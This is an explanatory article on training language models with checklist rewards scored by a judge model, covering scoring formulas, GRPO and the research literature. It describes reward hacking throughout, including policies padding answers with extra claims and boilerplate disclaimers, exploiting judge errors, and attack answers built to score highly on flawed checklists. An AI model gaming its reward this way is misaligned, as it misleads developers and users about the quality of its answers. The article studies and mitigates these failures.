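# Checklist rewards scored by a language model judge: weights, scoring, correlated items and reward hacking

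## How a checklist becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers to prompts and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can often compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running unit tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and much of the recent progress in reasoning models has come from it. Exact checks are rare in other fields. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes the reward in nearly all of them as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality developers want.

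No program can check whether a reply to a worried parent is good. The reply can be accurate but leave out the most important point, or complete but too long for a tired parent to read. For questions like this, developers have mostly relied on a reward model, a network that learns from many choices between two answers and then scores each new answer with a single number. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* notes that this takes a lot of preference data and gives developers little control over which qualities count. The reward model can also end up rewarding length or formatting. It costs less to have a strong language model rate each answer from 1 to 10, but that model must then determine each time what a good answer to the question would contain.

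A checklist, which most papers call a "rubric", is a list of yes-or-no requirements, or items, for a given prompt. The list is written in advance, usually by a separate language model. A language model acting as judge gives a verdict on each item, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward for the model being trained, called the policy.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, released 20,166 medical questions with an average of 7.5 checklist items each. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis over the first four hours. Two items, with a weight of 5 each, require the response to apply the standard formula and to recommend about 150 mEq. Four lighter items cover the arithmetic, the patient's lab values, the meaning of the base deficit and the reason for correcting only part of it. The last item, with a weight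 of −1, penalizes a response that never mentions the danger of overcorrection. The positive weights add up to 22, so an answer that does everything except recommend the right dose still scores 17.

When a checklist has a single item of weight 1 and a program judges it, the reward is the same as an ordinary verifiable reward. Gunjal and colleagues therefore present checklist rewards as a generalization of verifiable rewards, which is mathematically correct. But a language model judge lacks the program's reliability, and this causes many of the method's problems.

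### One training step

Each step starts from a prompt and its checklist. The policy writes a group of answers, called rollouts. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per prompt and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. If the judge takes the items one at a time, 16 rollouts for a prompt with 7.5 items need about 120 verdicts. Weak judges remain common partly because of cost, according to Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

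The simplest way to combine the verdicts is a weighted average. Write $c_j$ for the verdict on item $j$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) and $w_j$ for the item's weight. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

and it lies between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation; in their implicit variant the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one overall score.

Checklists also contain items for faults, such as inventing a lab result. One can phrase the item positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), as Gunjal and colleagues did in their experiments, and leave the formula alone. Mahmoud and colleagues instead define a reward in which a fault has a negative weight and its absence earns the points:

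$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\, c_j + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

(Every weight in their own data was positive.) HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, instead subtracts penalty points from the points earned and divides the result by the total positive points available.

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) use the HealthBench rule to score their company's own medical assistant. In one example, a clinician writes that a hemophilia patient keeps bleeding and losing blood pressure. The checklist gives +10 for telling the clinician to call for help within the first sentence or two, −10 for failing to direct them to emergency help, +7 for fluid resuscitation and +8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The assistant earned only the 7 points for fluids and incurred the penalty, for a total of −3 out of a possible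 25. The rule raises any negative score to 0. The formula from Mahmoud and colleagues gives 7/35, or 0.2, for the same verdicts.

A checklist's designers choose how large each penalty is. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of clinical evidence summaries that borrows the HealthBench formula, deducts 6 points for one fabricated citation, more than the 5 points it awards for getting both the direction and the estimate of an effect right.

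The rewards then go to a learning algorithm. In most of this work it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. The earlier standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of comparable size to predict how much reward to expect, and compares each answer with the prediction. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

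$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage means that the rollout scored above the average of the rollouts on the same prompt, so even a poor answer can have one if the others were worse. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO runs often use many samples per prompt because rollouts are compared only with each other.

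Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling that all the rollouts in a group share. For a given checklist, the two penalty formulas above differ only by a fixed shift and a fixed positive factor, so GRPO turns them into identical advantages. Only clipping negative scores to zero can change the advantages. Suppose three rollouts score −0.1, −0.5 and −0.9, and clipping raises all three to 0. The −0.9 rollout then gets the same advantage as the −0.1 rollout. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source port of the benchmark, lets individual scores go negative and clips only the average over conversations, so where the clipping happens matters when benchmark code is turned into a reward.

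The last part of the step is the update itself. Every token (a word or a piece of one) in a rollout receives the rollout's advantage. Let $\rho$ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Averaged over tokens and rollouts, GRPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. When $A$ is positive, raising the token's probability pays off until $\rho$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$. When $A$ is negative, lowering it pays off until $\rho$ falls to $1-\varepsilon$. The policy therefore moves in small steps. It also moves on whole answers, because all the sentences in a rollout share one advantage and nothing in the update singles out the sentence that earned the points.

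### A baby's fever

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever and asks what to do, and the baby is young enough to need medical care now. The four-item checklist gives weight 5 to telling the parent to seek urgent care, and weight 2 each to advice on hydration, taking the baby's temperature, and warning signs, for a total of 11. The policy writes four rollouts.

| Rollout | Items it meets | Reward | Advantage |
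|---|---|---|---|
| P | urgent referral only | 5/11 = 0.455 | −0.13 |
| Q | hydration, temperature, warning signs | 6/11 = 0.545 | +0.13 |
| R | all four | 1 | +1.41 |
| S | none | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the population standard deviation is 0.355. (Software that divides by $G-1$ would give advantages of ±0.11 and ±1.22, with the same signs.) P has a negative advantage, so the update makes every sentence in P a little less likely, including the one that sends the parent to a doctor. Q has a positive advantage, so its sentences become more likely. Training therefore favours Q over P, even though Q omits the referral. The referral is the heaviest item on the list, but the other three together weigh 6.

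R reduces this effect considerably. It contains the referral and has by far the largest advantage, so the policy learns to include the referral more often as long as it sometimes writes an answer like R. The harm comes mainly when it doesn't. In a group of eight answers like P and eight like Q, the rewards still differ by only 0.09, but that difference is now the group's entire spread. Dividing by the standard deviation turns it into advantages of exactly −1 and +1, so a small difference in reward pushes the policy strongly away from the referral.

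### Reward hacking, and the two rewards that reveal it

Reward hacking means raising the training reward while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses a stricter definition, which requires the true objective to fall. The broader definition suits checklists better, because a training run has also failed if its reward keeps rising but its answers don't improve.

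Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite order. In their example, cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but a cleaning robot's reward counts each room as 1. The robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1), although the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5). The fever example has the same structure, with checklist items in place of rooms. The checklist is hackable even before training, because it and the true reward rank a policy that always writes P and a policy that always writes Q in opposite order.

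Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. Nobody expects a checklist of seven or eight sentences to rank every possible policy exactly as a good physician would. Practically every useful checklist is therefore hackable in this sense, and the definition can't separate good checklists from bad ones. Researchers can, however, measure how far hacking has gone in a given training run.

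Researchers can check for reward hacking by comparing the training reward, which comes from the judge inside the loop, with a reference reward from stronger or independent judges. The reference judges' scores serve only as a check and never influence the policy's updates. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and required unanimity, while keeping the checklist and the formula unchanged. If the training reward climbs and the reference reward stays flat, the policy has probably learned to get favorable verdicts that better judges would not give. The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, but Mahmoud and colleagues treat the panel only as a stronger reference, not as ground truth.

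This comparison misses failures caused by the checklist itself. All of the verdicts in the fever example are correct, so a perfect judge would also give P 0.455 and Q 0.545. The training and reference rewards would match, even though the parent still isn't told that the baby needs a doctor. The reference can catch this kind of failure only if it also drops the checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues ran this second check with strong judges that rated the answers without seeing any items.

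### From written principles to a checklist for each prompt

Language models were trained against written requirements before checklists were used for this. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wrote 16 principles for harmless behaviour. For each pair of responses to a harmful prompt, they drew one principle at random and asked a language model which response fitted it better. They trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons, plus human comparisons for helpfulness, and then trained the policy against the preference model. The method was new in replacing human labels of harm with written principles. When they trained for too long, the policy hacked the reward by becoming overly harsh or by adding boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to most hostile prompts.

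*Constitutional AI* also had an earlier, supervised stage, which finetuned the policy on responses that a language model had criticized and revised according to the principles. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the principles affected the reward only through the preference model. In OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) instead divided a set of rules on refusals into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether the response contains a short apology or judgmental language. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true, and a sum of these probabilities, with learned weights, went directly into the reward during training. They did this partly because human raters had applied their own standards. In one experiment, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help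 users in other countries.

The method of Mu and colleagues scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combines safety and usefulness, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. But a baseline trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so most of the gap between the first two seems to reflect how often the human-feedback model refused harmless requests. The method's rules depended on the type of request, not the individual prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the move to prompt-specific checklists in Bayesian terms, treating a constitution as a prior over the criteria for a good answer and a checklist as that prior updated on the prompt.

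The format for checklist rewards came from HealthBench, a test that later training work has borrowed from heavily. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. A judge model checks each criterion in a separate call, according to the Inspect Evals documentation. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, including 35,028 of the 41,180 in the large subset that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used to grade Google's AI Overviews. Criteria for content to include outnumbered criteria for content to avoid by more than two to one.

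The remaining criteria recur across conversations and come from a set of 34 consensus criteria on behaviour such as referring emergencies. OpenAI labels the corresponding subset of the benchmark "Validated by 2+ Physicians". *RubricsTree* (2026) used this subset for reinforcement learning, arguing that the criteria are deterministic and unambiguous.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physician verdicts on the benchmark's 34 criteria and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. The physicians seem to have agreed that these criteria matter, but agreed less on whether a given answer meets them. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge, matched physicians about as well as they matched each other. It is hard to say what would make a judge more accurate on the cases where physicians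 disagree.

Two papers from July 2025 used per-prompt checklists in training. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated checklists for 130,000 user instructions. They had models write responses of varying quality, then asked a larger model to list the ways a response could fail. The judge scored each item from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 samples, and a small program helped with items that code can check. The training was simpler than the GRPO loop. For each instruction, they compared two responses by weighted score and trained on the pair with direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses.

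Checklist training raised the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 71.4 to 75.3 on FollowBench (the share of instructions with every constraint satisfied), from 78.1 to 84.1 on InFoBench and from 51.3 to 54.6 on Arena-Hard. When the same 72-billion-parameter judge gave one overall score without a checklist, the results were 70.3, 76.1 and 51.0, so the gain came from the checklist and not just from the judge. The paper's title slightly overstates the case, because one reward model, Skywork, did much better than checklists on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval (44.8 against 36.2), though it made the model worse at FollowBench. Viswanathan and colleagues also found an early case of reward hacking, in which some policies wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. To fix this, they added an item to every checklist requiring a direct answer without padding.

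Gunjal and colleagues moved the checklist into the GRPO loop, so the judge scores new rollouts from the policy as it trains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. Their main baseline was the same training with a direct rating from 1 to 10 as the reward. The best checklist variant was the implicit one, in which the judge gives one overall score. It improved on that baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

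Some of the 31% improvement on HealthBench could come from answers that exploit the judge's errors, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, with no independent reference. When Mahmoud and colleagues later compared GPT-4o-mini with their panel's majority vote, it agreed on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but much harder to fake, because that benchmark has an answer key.

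Gunjal and colleagues ran a further experiment on HealthBench's own prompts to separate the effect of the checklist from that of the reference answer a model usually consults when writing it. Training on direct ratings led to a score of 23.9%. Training on ratings against a reference answer led to 31.7%, about the same as the 32.0% for checklists written without a reference. Checklists that a model wrote using the reference answer led to 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for checklists written by people.

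## What the items ask for and what they leave out

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but training sets can have more than 100,000 prompts, so language models write most of the items used in training. Whoever writes them has to predict, before training starts, what will separate a good answer from a bad one.

### Where items come from

Expert checklist writers start by working out what the user wants. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which describes expert checklists for training, the writers read several model responses and restate the user's intent before they write any items. If someone asks for help improving their Spanish, a checklist based only on the literal request rewards beginner vocabulary lists, and training then teaches the model to produce them. The usual advice is to have each item test one thing, but the paper warns that applying this literally degrades the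 reward. It recommends that each item test the smallest unit that is still meaningful.

Items written for the specific question also seem to work better than general ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written checklists of both kinds on how often they scored a human-written response above one that a model had written to fit a random checklist. The question-specific checklists were consistently more accurate.

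*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automated checklist writing for about 110,000 prompts. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each draft a checklist from the prompt, a reference answer and some principles for good items. The reference answer keeps the drafts from becoming generic. A further step merges the drafts and removes duplicates. Finally, a model compares two of the highest-scoring answers and adds items for what makes an excellent answer exceptional. For example, a check that some code is correct might become a check that it handles an edge case in linear time. Medical and writing prompts end up with more than 30 items on average.

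Qwen3-14B-Base scored 60.9 on HealthBench when trained with checklists that one model wrote directly. The three stages raised the score to 63.8, then 65.0, then 66.2.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) started instead from pairs of answers with a known preference. A model receives the prompt, both answers and the label, and writes "hard rules", which restate explicit constraints in the prompt, and "principles", which describe less explicit qualities of the better answer. The model then uses the checklist to predict which answer was preferred, and Liu and colleagues discard the checklist if the prediction is wrong. This is a fairly easy test, because the model wrote the items from the same pair. For the medical and science prompts, the labels come from reward models rather than people, so any bias these models have toward length or formatting can pass into the items.

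Unlike a reference answer, a rejected answer gives an example of how a response goes wrong, but it shows only the faults it happens to have.

### Why a perfect judge can reward a worse answer

A doctor could probably list in a few minutes what a good reply about a baby's fever should contain, but nobody could list every way the reply might be false, misleading or confusing. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The checklist covers only the capital, so the response gets full reward without any mistake by the judge.

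Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish presence items, which reward a response for containing something, from absence items, which reward it for avoiding an error or fault. Suppose that a checklist has only presence items and that the judge is always right. Adding a passage $z$ to a response $y$ can satisfy items that $y$ missed. It can't undo items that $y$ already met, unless it contradicts them. So

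$$r(y + z) \ge r(y)$$

however bad $z$ is. False statements, repetition and digressions cost nothing, and any extra paragraph has some chance of satisfying another item. The policy doesn't see the checklist while it writes, which probably strengthens the incentive, since covering more ground is a good way to satisfy unknown requirements.

The obvious fix is to add an item requiring that the response contain no false statements, but this is much harder to judge than a presence item because the judge has to check every claim instead of finding one passage. A yes-or-no item also deducts its weight only once, so false claims after the first don't lower the score any further.

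Checklists can fail to cover faults other than factual errors. In the medical checklists that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examined, no item forbade burying the key advice under other material or recommending an unnecessary high-risk test.

### The same answers, judged with and without the checklist

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether checklist training makes answers worse even when the judge is good. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts with RubricHub checklists, using GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. This judge agreed with the majority of their reference panel on 92% of items, so judge errors (covered in the next section) affected these runs less than their runs with GPT-4o-mini.

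Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 prompts. The three panel models judged the answers with and without the checklist. Without it, they rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and gave an overall score. They judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. A majority of the panel picked a winner under both methods on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the majority chose the trained model with the checklist and the untrained model without it.

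| Rating without the checklist | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The only dimension that improved was completeness, which is closest to what presence items measure. The training judge's quality also mattered. Overall quality fell in all four main runs, by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but by only 0.95 and 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B.

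The 78.4% figure depends partly on the instructions. Judges without the checklist were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a response that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That's a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalizes almost exactly the kind of answer that checklist training produces. A more neutral prompt might have given a smaller majority.

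*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal in medicine with a different policy, different judges and three training seeds, so the reversal doesn't depend on this one prompt. When judging without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. In writing and dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model, and in science they disagreed almost completely. Checklist training therefore doesn't always make answers worse, and the result can depend heavily on the judge. The paper attributes the reversal more to summing the items than to the items themselves, a rival explanation that a later section examines.

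### Presence items carry most of the weight

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify all 12,956 items on the 500 checklists. Presence items carried 90.2% of the weight and absence items 8.6%, with the rest uncategorized. Items that required a specific assertion, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, carried 49.4%. Items that required several entities, such as three symptoms, carried 17.9%, style items 11.3% and safety disclaimers 8.4%.

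During training, the share of presence items that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can satisfy many of these with boilerplate. But when each category's gain is multiplied by its weight, disclaimers account for only about a fifth of the total improvement, and specific assertions for a little under half. So part of the higher reward came from the policy learning to state more of the medical facts that the items required.

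The trained model also satisfied the items that require correctness slightly more often (39.1%, up from 36.2%), even though the judges without the checklist rated its answers as less correct. These items had only 3.6% of the weight and probably missed many of the new errors.

The answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average, and the number of false claims rose too. To see how this relates to the items, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training. They did not pool the prompts because hard prompts tend to have both lower checklist scores and more errors, which would hide the relationship. Within prompts, satisfaction of presence items correlated with length (0.53), the number of claims (0.44) and the number of false claims (0.20), but its correlation with the *share* of claims that were false was almost exactly zero. Answers that satisfied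 more presence items therefore seem to have contained more false claims because they made more claims, rather than because each claim was less reliable. Satisfaction of absence items did not correlate with length.

HealthBench's physician-written criteria are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence items and 22.5% on absence items. On HealthBench prompts, the same trained model's answers were 1.7 times as long as the untrained model's, compared with 2.8 times on the original prompts. Its overall rating without a checklist was only 0.24 points lower than the untrained model's, compared with 1.02 points lower on the original prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues consider these smaller effects consistent with HealthBench's better balance, but the difference more likely comes from the prompts. The model never trained on HealthBench's items, and the judges who gave these ratings never saw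 them, so the balance of the items can't explain why the ratings fell less.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The direct test would be to change the share of absence items and retrain, which they didn't do. They also relied on language models for all the ratings and trained each configuration with one seed.

Li and colleagues had already run something close to the direct test when they built RubricHub, and they found that penalties lowered the score. A model trained with only positively weighted items scored 66.2 on HealthBench, compared with 63.2 when penalties for faults were included. They attributed the drop to the judge's low accuracy on penalty items and left the penalties out. The imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found in RubricHub is therefore partly deliberate.

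This result is evidence against simply adding penalties, at least with the judge that Li and colleagues used. It is weaker evidence that leaving penalties out is harmless, because about three quarters of HealthBench's weight is on presence items, so it also rewards added content. Judges without a checklist might have preferred the model trained with penalties. For now, checklist writers have no good option, because catching the faults that training encourages requires absence items, which judges handle badly.

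### Do errors matter most among the best answers?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that reward hacking comes mainly from a failure to distinguish excellent answers from very good ones.

Their argument concerns training that maximizes a reward $r$ minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the untrained model $\pi_0$. The optimal policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

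so an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Now rank the untrained model's answers by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Suppose that the training reward shuffles this order, so that an answer with true rank $q$ gets reward $f(q)$. The trained policy's expected true rank is then a weighted average,

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}$$

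where $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true rank of the answer that gets reward $u$. The weight $w(u)$ grows exponentially with the reward, so high-reward answers count far more than the others. With $\beta = 0.2$, the answer with the highest reward has about 150 times the weight of the one with the lowest.

Suppose the reward reverses the order of the best half of the answers. As $\beta$ shrinks and optimization gets stronger, the policy converges on the answer with the highest reward, which is now one of median quality, no better than the policy's average answer before training. If the reward instead reverses the worst half, the policy still converges on the best answer. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward which ranks only the top 10% correctly can come close to the ideal result at moderate amounts of drift.

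One method improves checklists by comparing strong answers. Each round starts by scoring a pool of answers with the current checklist. GPT-4.1 then identifies what distinguishes the top two and revises the checklist to capture the difference. In one example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until a new item required the response to mention urgent imaging, which only one of them did.

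On pairs of strong answers, the original checklists agreed with GPT-4.1's preference only 40.3% of the time, with ties counted as wrong. Four rounds of comparison raised this to 49.2%, or 47.9% when the answers came from a more diverse set of models. The diverse version gave the best training results despite its slightly lower agreement. On health prompts, the policy trained with it beat Qwen3-8B in 34.4% of comparisons, up from 21.7% with the original checklists. Refinement also delayed the decline that came with further training, but didn't prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the checklists and judged the comparisons, so these win rates can't show whether people would have agreed.

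The findings of Mahmoud and colleagues partly fit this argument. Training moved the policy toward answers that the checklist scores highly, and judges without the checklist often rated those answers worse. But the theorem only shows where errors do the most damage, not which errors to expect. It also assumes that the reward depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same reward. Presence items violate this assumption, because the longer of two equally good answers tends to satisfy more of them.

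Comparing strong answers also doesn't seem to be enough to fix the problem, and I suspect the method has an inherent gap. RubricHub's final stage makes a similar comparison, and Mahmoud and colleagues still found their reversal with RubricHub checklists. RubricHub makes the comparison only once, though, so more rounds might have helped.

Items written by comparing good answers describe how those answers differ. If none of the answers has a particular fault, such as a habit the policy picks up only during training, the comparison can't produce an item that penalizes it.

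Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the revisions they counted in the health domain. About 16.7% of the revisions required some explicit statement or justification, while 6.6% added penalties or prohibitions. The penalties came more often from comparing weaker answers than from comparing stronger ones.

### Attacking a checklist before training

Another way to find missing items is to write bad answers on purpose. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to measure how easily a model can exploit model-written checklists. Each task has a small set of documents and a question that the documents can't answer, so an honest response has to say so. Eleven models wrote checklists. Claude Opus 5 then tried to write a high-scoring answer for each checklist, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored it alongside an honest one. The attack succeeded if this answer scored at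 least as high as the honest one and Claude Opus 5, also acting as a checker, found that it broke the task's rules on what the evidence supports.

Across 150 tasks, the attacks succeeded against 8% of the checklists from Claude Opus 5 and 26% of those from GPT-5.4-mini, with the other nine models in between. One task required a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents reported no prevention trials. An item in a checklist from Claude Sonnet gave full marks for answering 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant zero probability. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest response scored 36. This failure differs from an omission because the item itself requires a false conclusion.

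On the 45 hardest tasks, telling the checklist writers to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced successful attacks only from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol. No attacks succeeded on the same tasks when the checklists were based on each task's list of permitted and prohibited claims. Better items can therefore prevent these attacks when their writer knows what to rule out.

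The rates depend heavily on the checker. The same set of 45 attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The study is therefore better evidence that model-written checklists have this weakness than of how common the weakness is.

Yang and colleagues use similar attacks to repair checklists in a method called RubricArmor. In each round, an attacker writes a response meant to satisfy every item despite a serious defect. The attack counts only if the judge gives the response full reward and a separate model confirms that the defect substantially lowers the response's quality. A repair model then revises the checklist. The method accepts the revision only if the bad response now fails at least one item and a reviewer agrees that the other valid items are intact. The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in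 a row without an accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues tested the checklists by measuring how often each method's checklists gave the better of two answers the higher score, averaged over nine sets of answer pairs. RubricArmor reached 77.09%, compared with 70.11% for checklists that a model wrote directly and 73.97% for the best alternative, the method of Zhang and colleagues. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker described possible defects but wrote no response, and to 72.80% when it wrote responses that satisfied the checklist but had no deliberate defects. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a concrete bad answer that satisfies the checklist. The checklists barely grew, from an average of 4.36 to 4.66 items on one benchmark, so the improvement came mostly from better items.

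The gain varied with the model that wrote the checklists. On the benchmark JudgeBench, accuracy rose by 11.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but by only 0.9 with GLM-5.1, which had started at 85.4%.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies on checklists for 2,000 chat prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and metric. In one of the two exceptions, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method of Zhang and colleagues had a slightly higher win rate on AlpacaEval (39.99% against 39.64%), but RubricArmor led by 33.64% to 31.89% after a correction for length. One would expect this if comparing strong answers mostly adds requirements for content, though the margins are small.

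These results don't show that RubricArmor would prevent the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Its checklists had four or five items for the pairs on JudgeBench, whereas the medical checklists averaged about 26. Yang and colleagues also didn't compare judges with and without the checklist after training. Each repair closes only the gap that an attack has exposed. For example, an item requiring the answer to place Paris in Europe won't catch a false population figure. Accuracy levelled off after the early rounds, but the attacker may have stopped finding gaps while some remained. A policy in training tries far more answers than the attacker does, which is one reason methods such as *MetaRubric* (2026) keep revising the items during training.

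## How the judge decides yes or no, and how a model learns to exploit its errors

Even a complete checklist needs a judge that can apply it. The judge reads the prompt, the policy's response and one or more items, then answers yes or no for each item. It often has no reference answer, so it has to rely on the item's wording and its own knowledge.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sorts judging procedures by three choices. The judge can answer yes or no, or give a rating from 0 to 10. It can write an explanation before the verdict, after it or not at all. It can take one item per call or the whole checklist. In a common setup for open-ended tasks, the judge takes one item per call and writes an explanation before answering yes or no.

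### One item or the whole list

The usual argument for judging each item in a separate call is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of the others. Psychologists have documented it in human raters since 1920, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites related effects in language models as a reason for separate calls. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of judges on instruction following, found separate calls more reliable. It suggests this is likely because a judge working through a whole list can miss individual items.

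The medical checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues used average about 26 items. For a group of 16 rollouts, judging each item in a separate call would take about 415 calls, while judging the whole list at once takes only 16. Their judge takes the whole list and, for each item, writes a short explanation and then true or false. They instruct it to mark an item true only if the response satisfies every part, unless the parts are only examples after a phrase like "such as".

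When Mahmoud and colleagues tried separate calls on medical answers that experts had labelled, the judge's agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Using a single call therefore probably explains few of the errors in their experiments.

Judging items separately can also cause errors. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe an open-source toolkit that judges each item in a separate call. They tested it on chemistry exam answers that teaching assistants had graded against 27 items. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human graders on 81% of verdicts across all items, but on only 16% for an item that gives credit for *partially* explaining how potential energy relates to ionization energy. A neighbouring item covers the full explanation, and the graders seem to have used the partial item only for students who missed the full one. A judge given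 only the partial item lacks this context, so it would also credit students who explained everything. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the disagreement to the general difficulty of partial credit, but the missing context seems at least as likely a cause.

### Explaining before answering

A language model writes one token at a time, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if the judge writes it before the verdict. *RubricEval* found that reasoning made verdicts more reliable, probably because it makes the judge look for evidence in the response. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tested judges on the work of research agents, found that reasoning helped most when strong judges checked final reports, but had mixed effects when judges had to follow an agent's work over many steps.

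Long explanations take a lot of compute. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge to reason at different lengths. They measured how well each version agreed with a larger judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
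| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Raising the judges' effort from medium to high added about 3 points but used nearly five times as many tokens. These judges rated whole responses from 0 to 9, so the trade-off may differ for yes-or-no items. In the training runs, the reasoning judges used as many machines as the policy.

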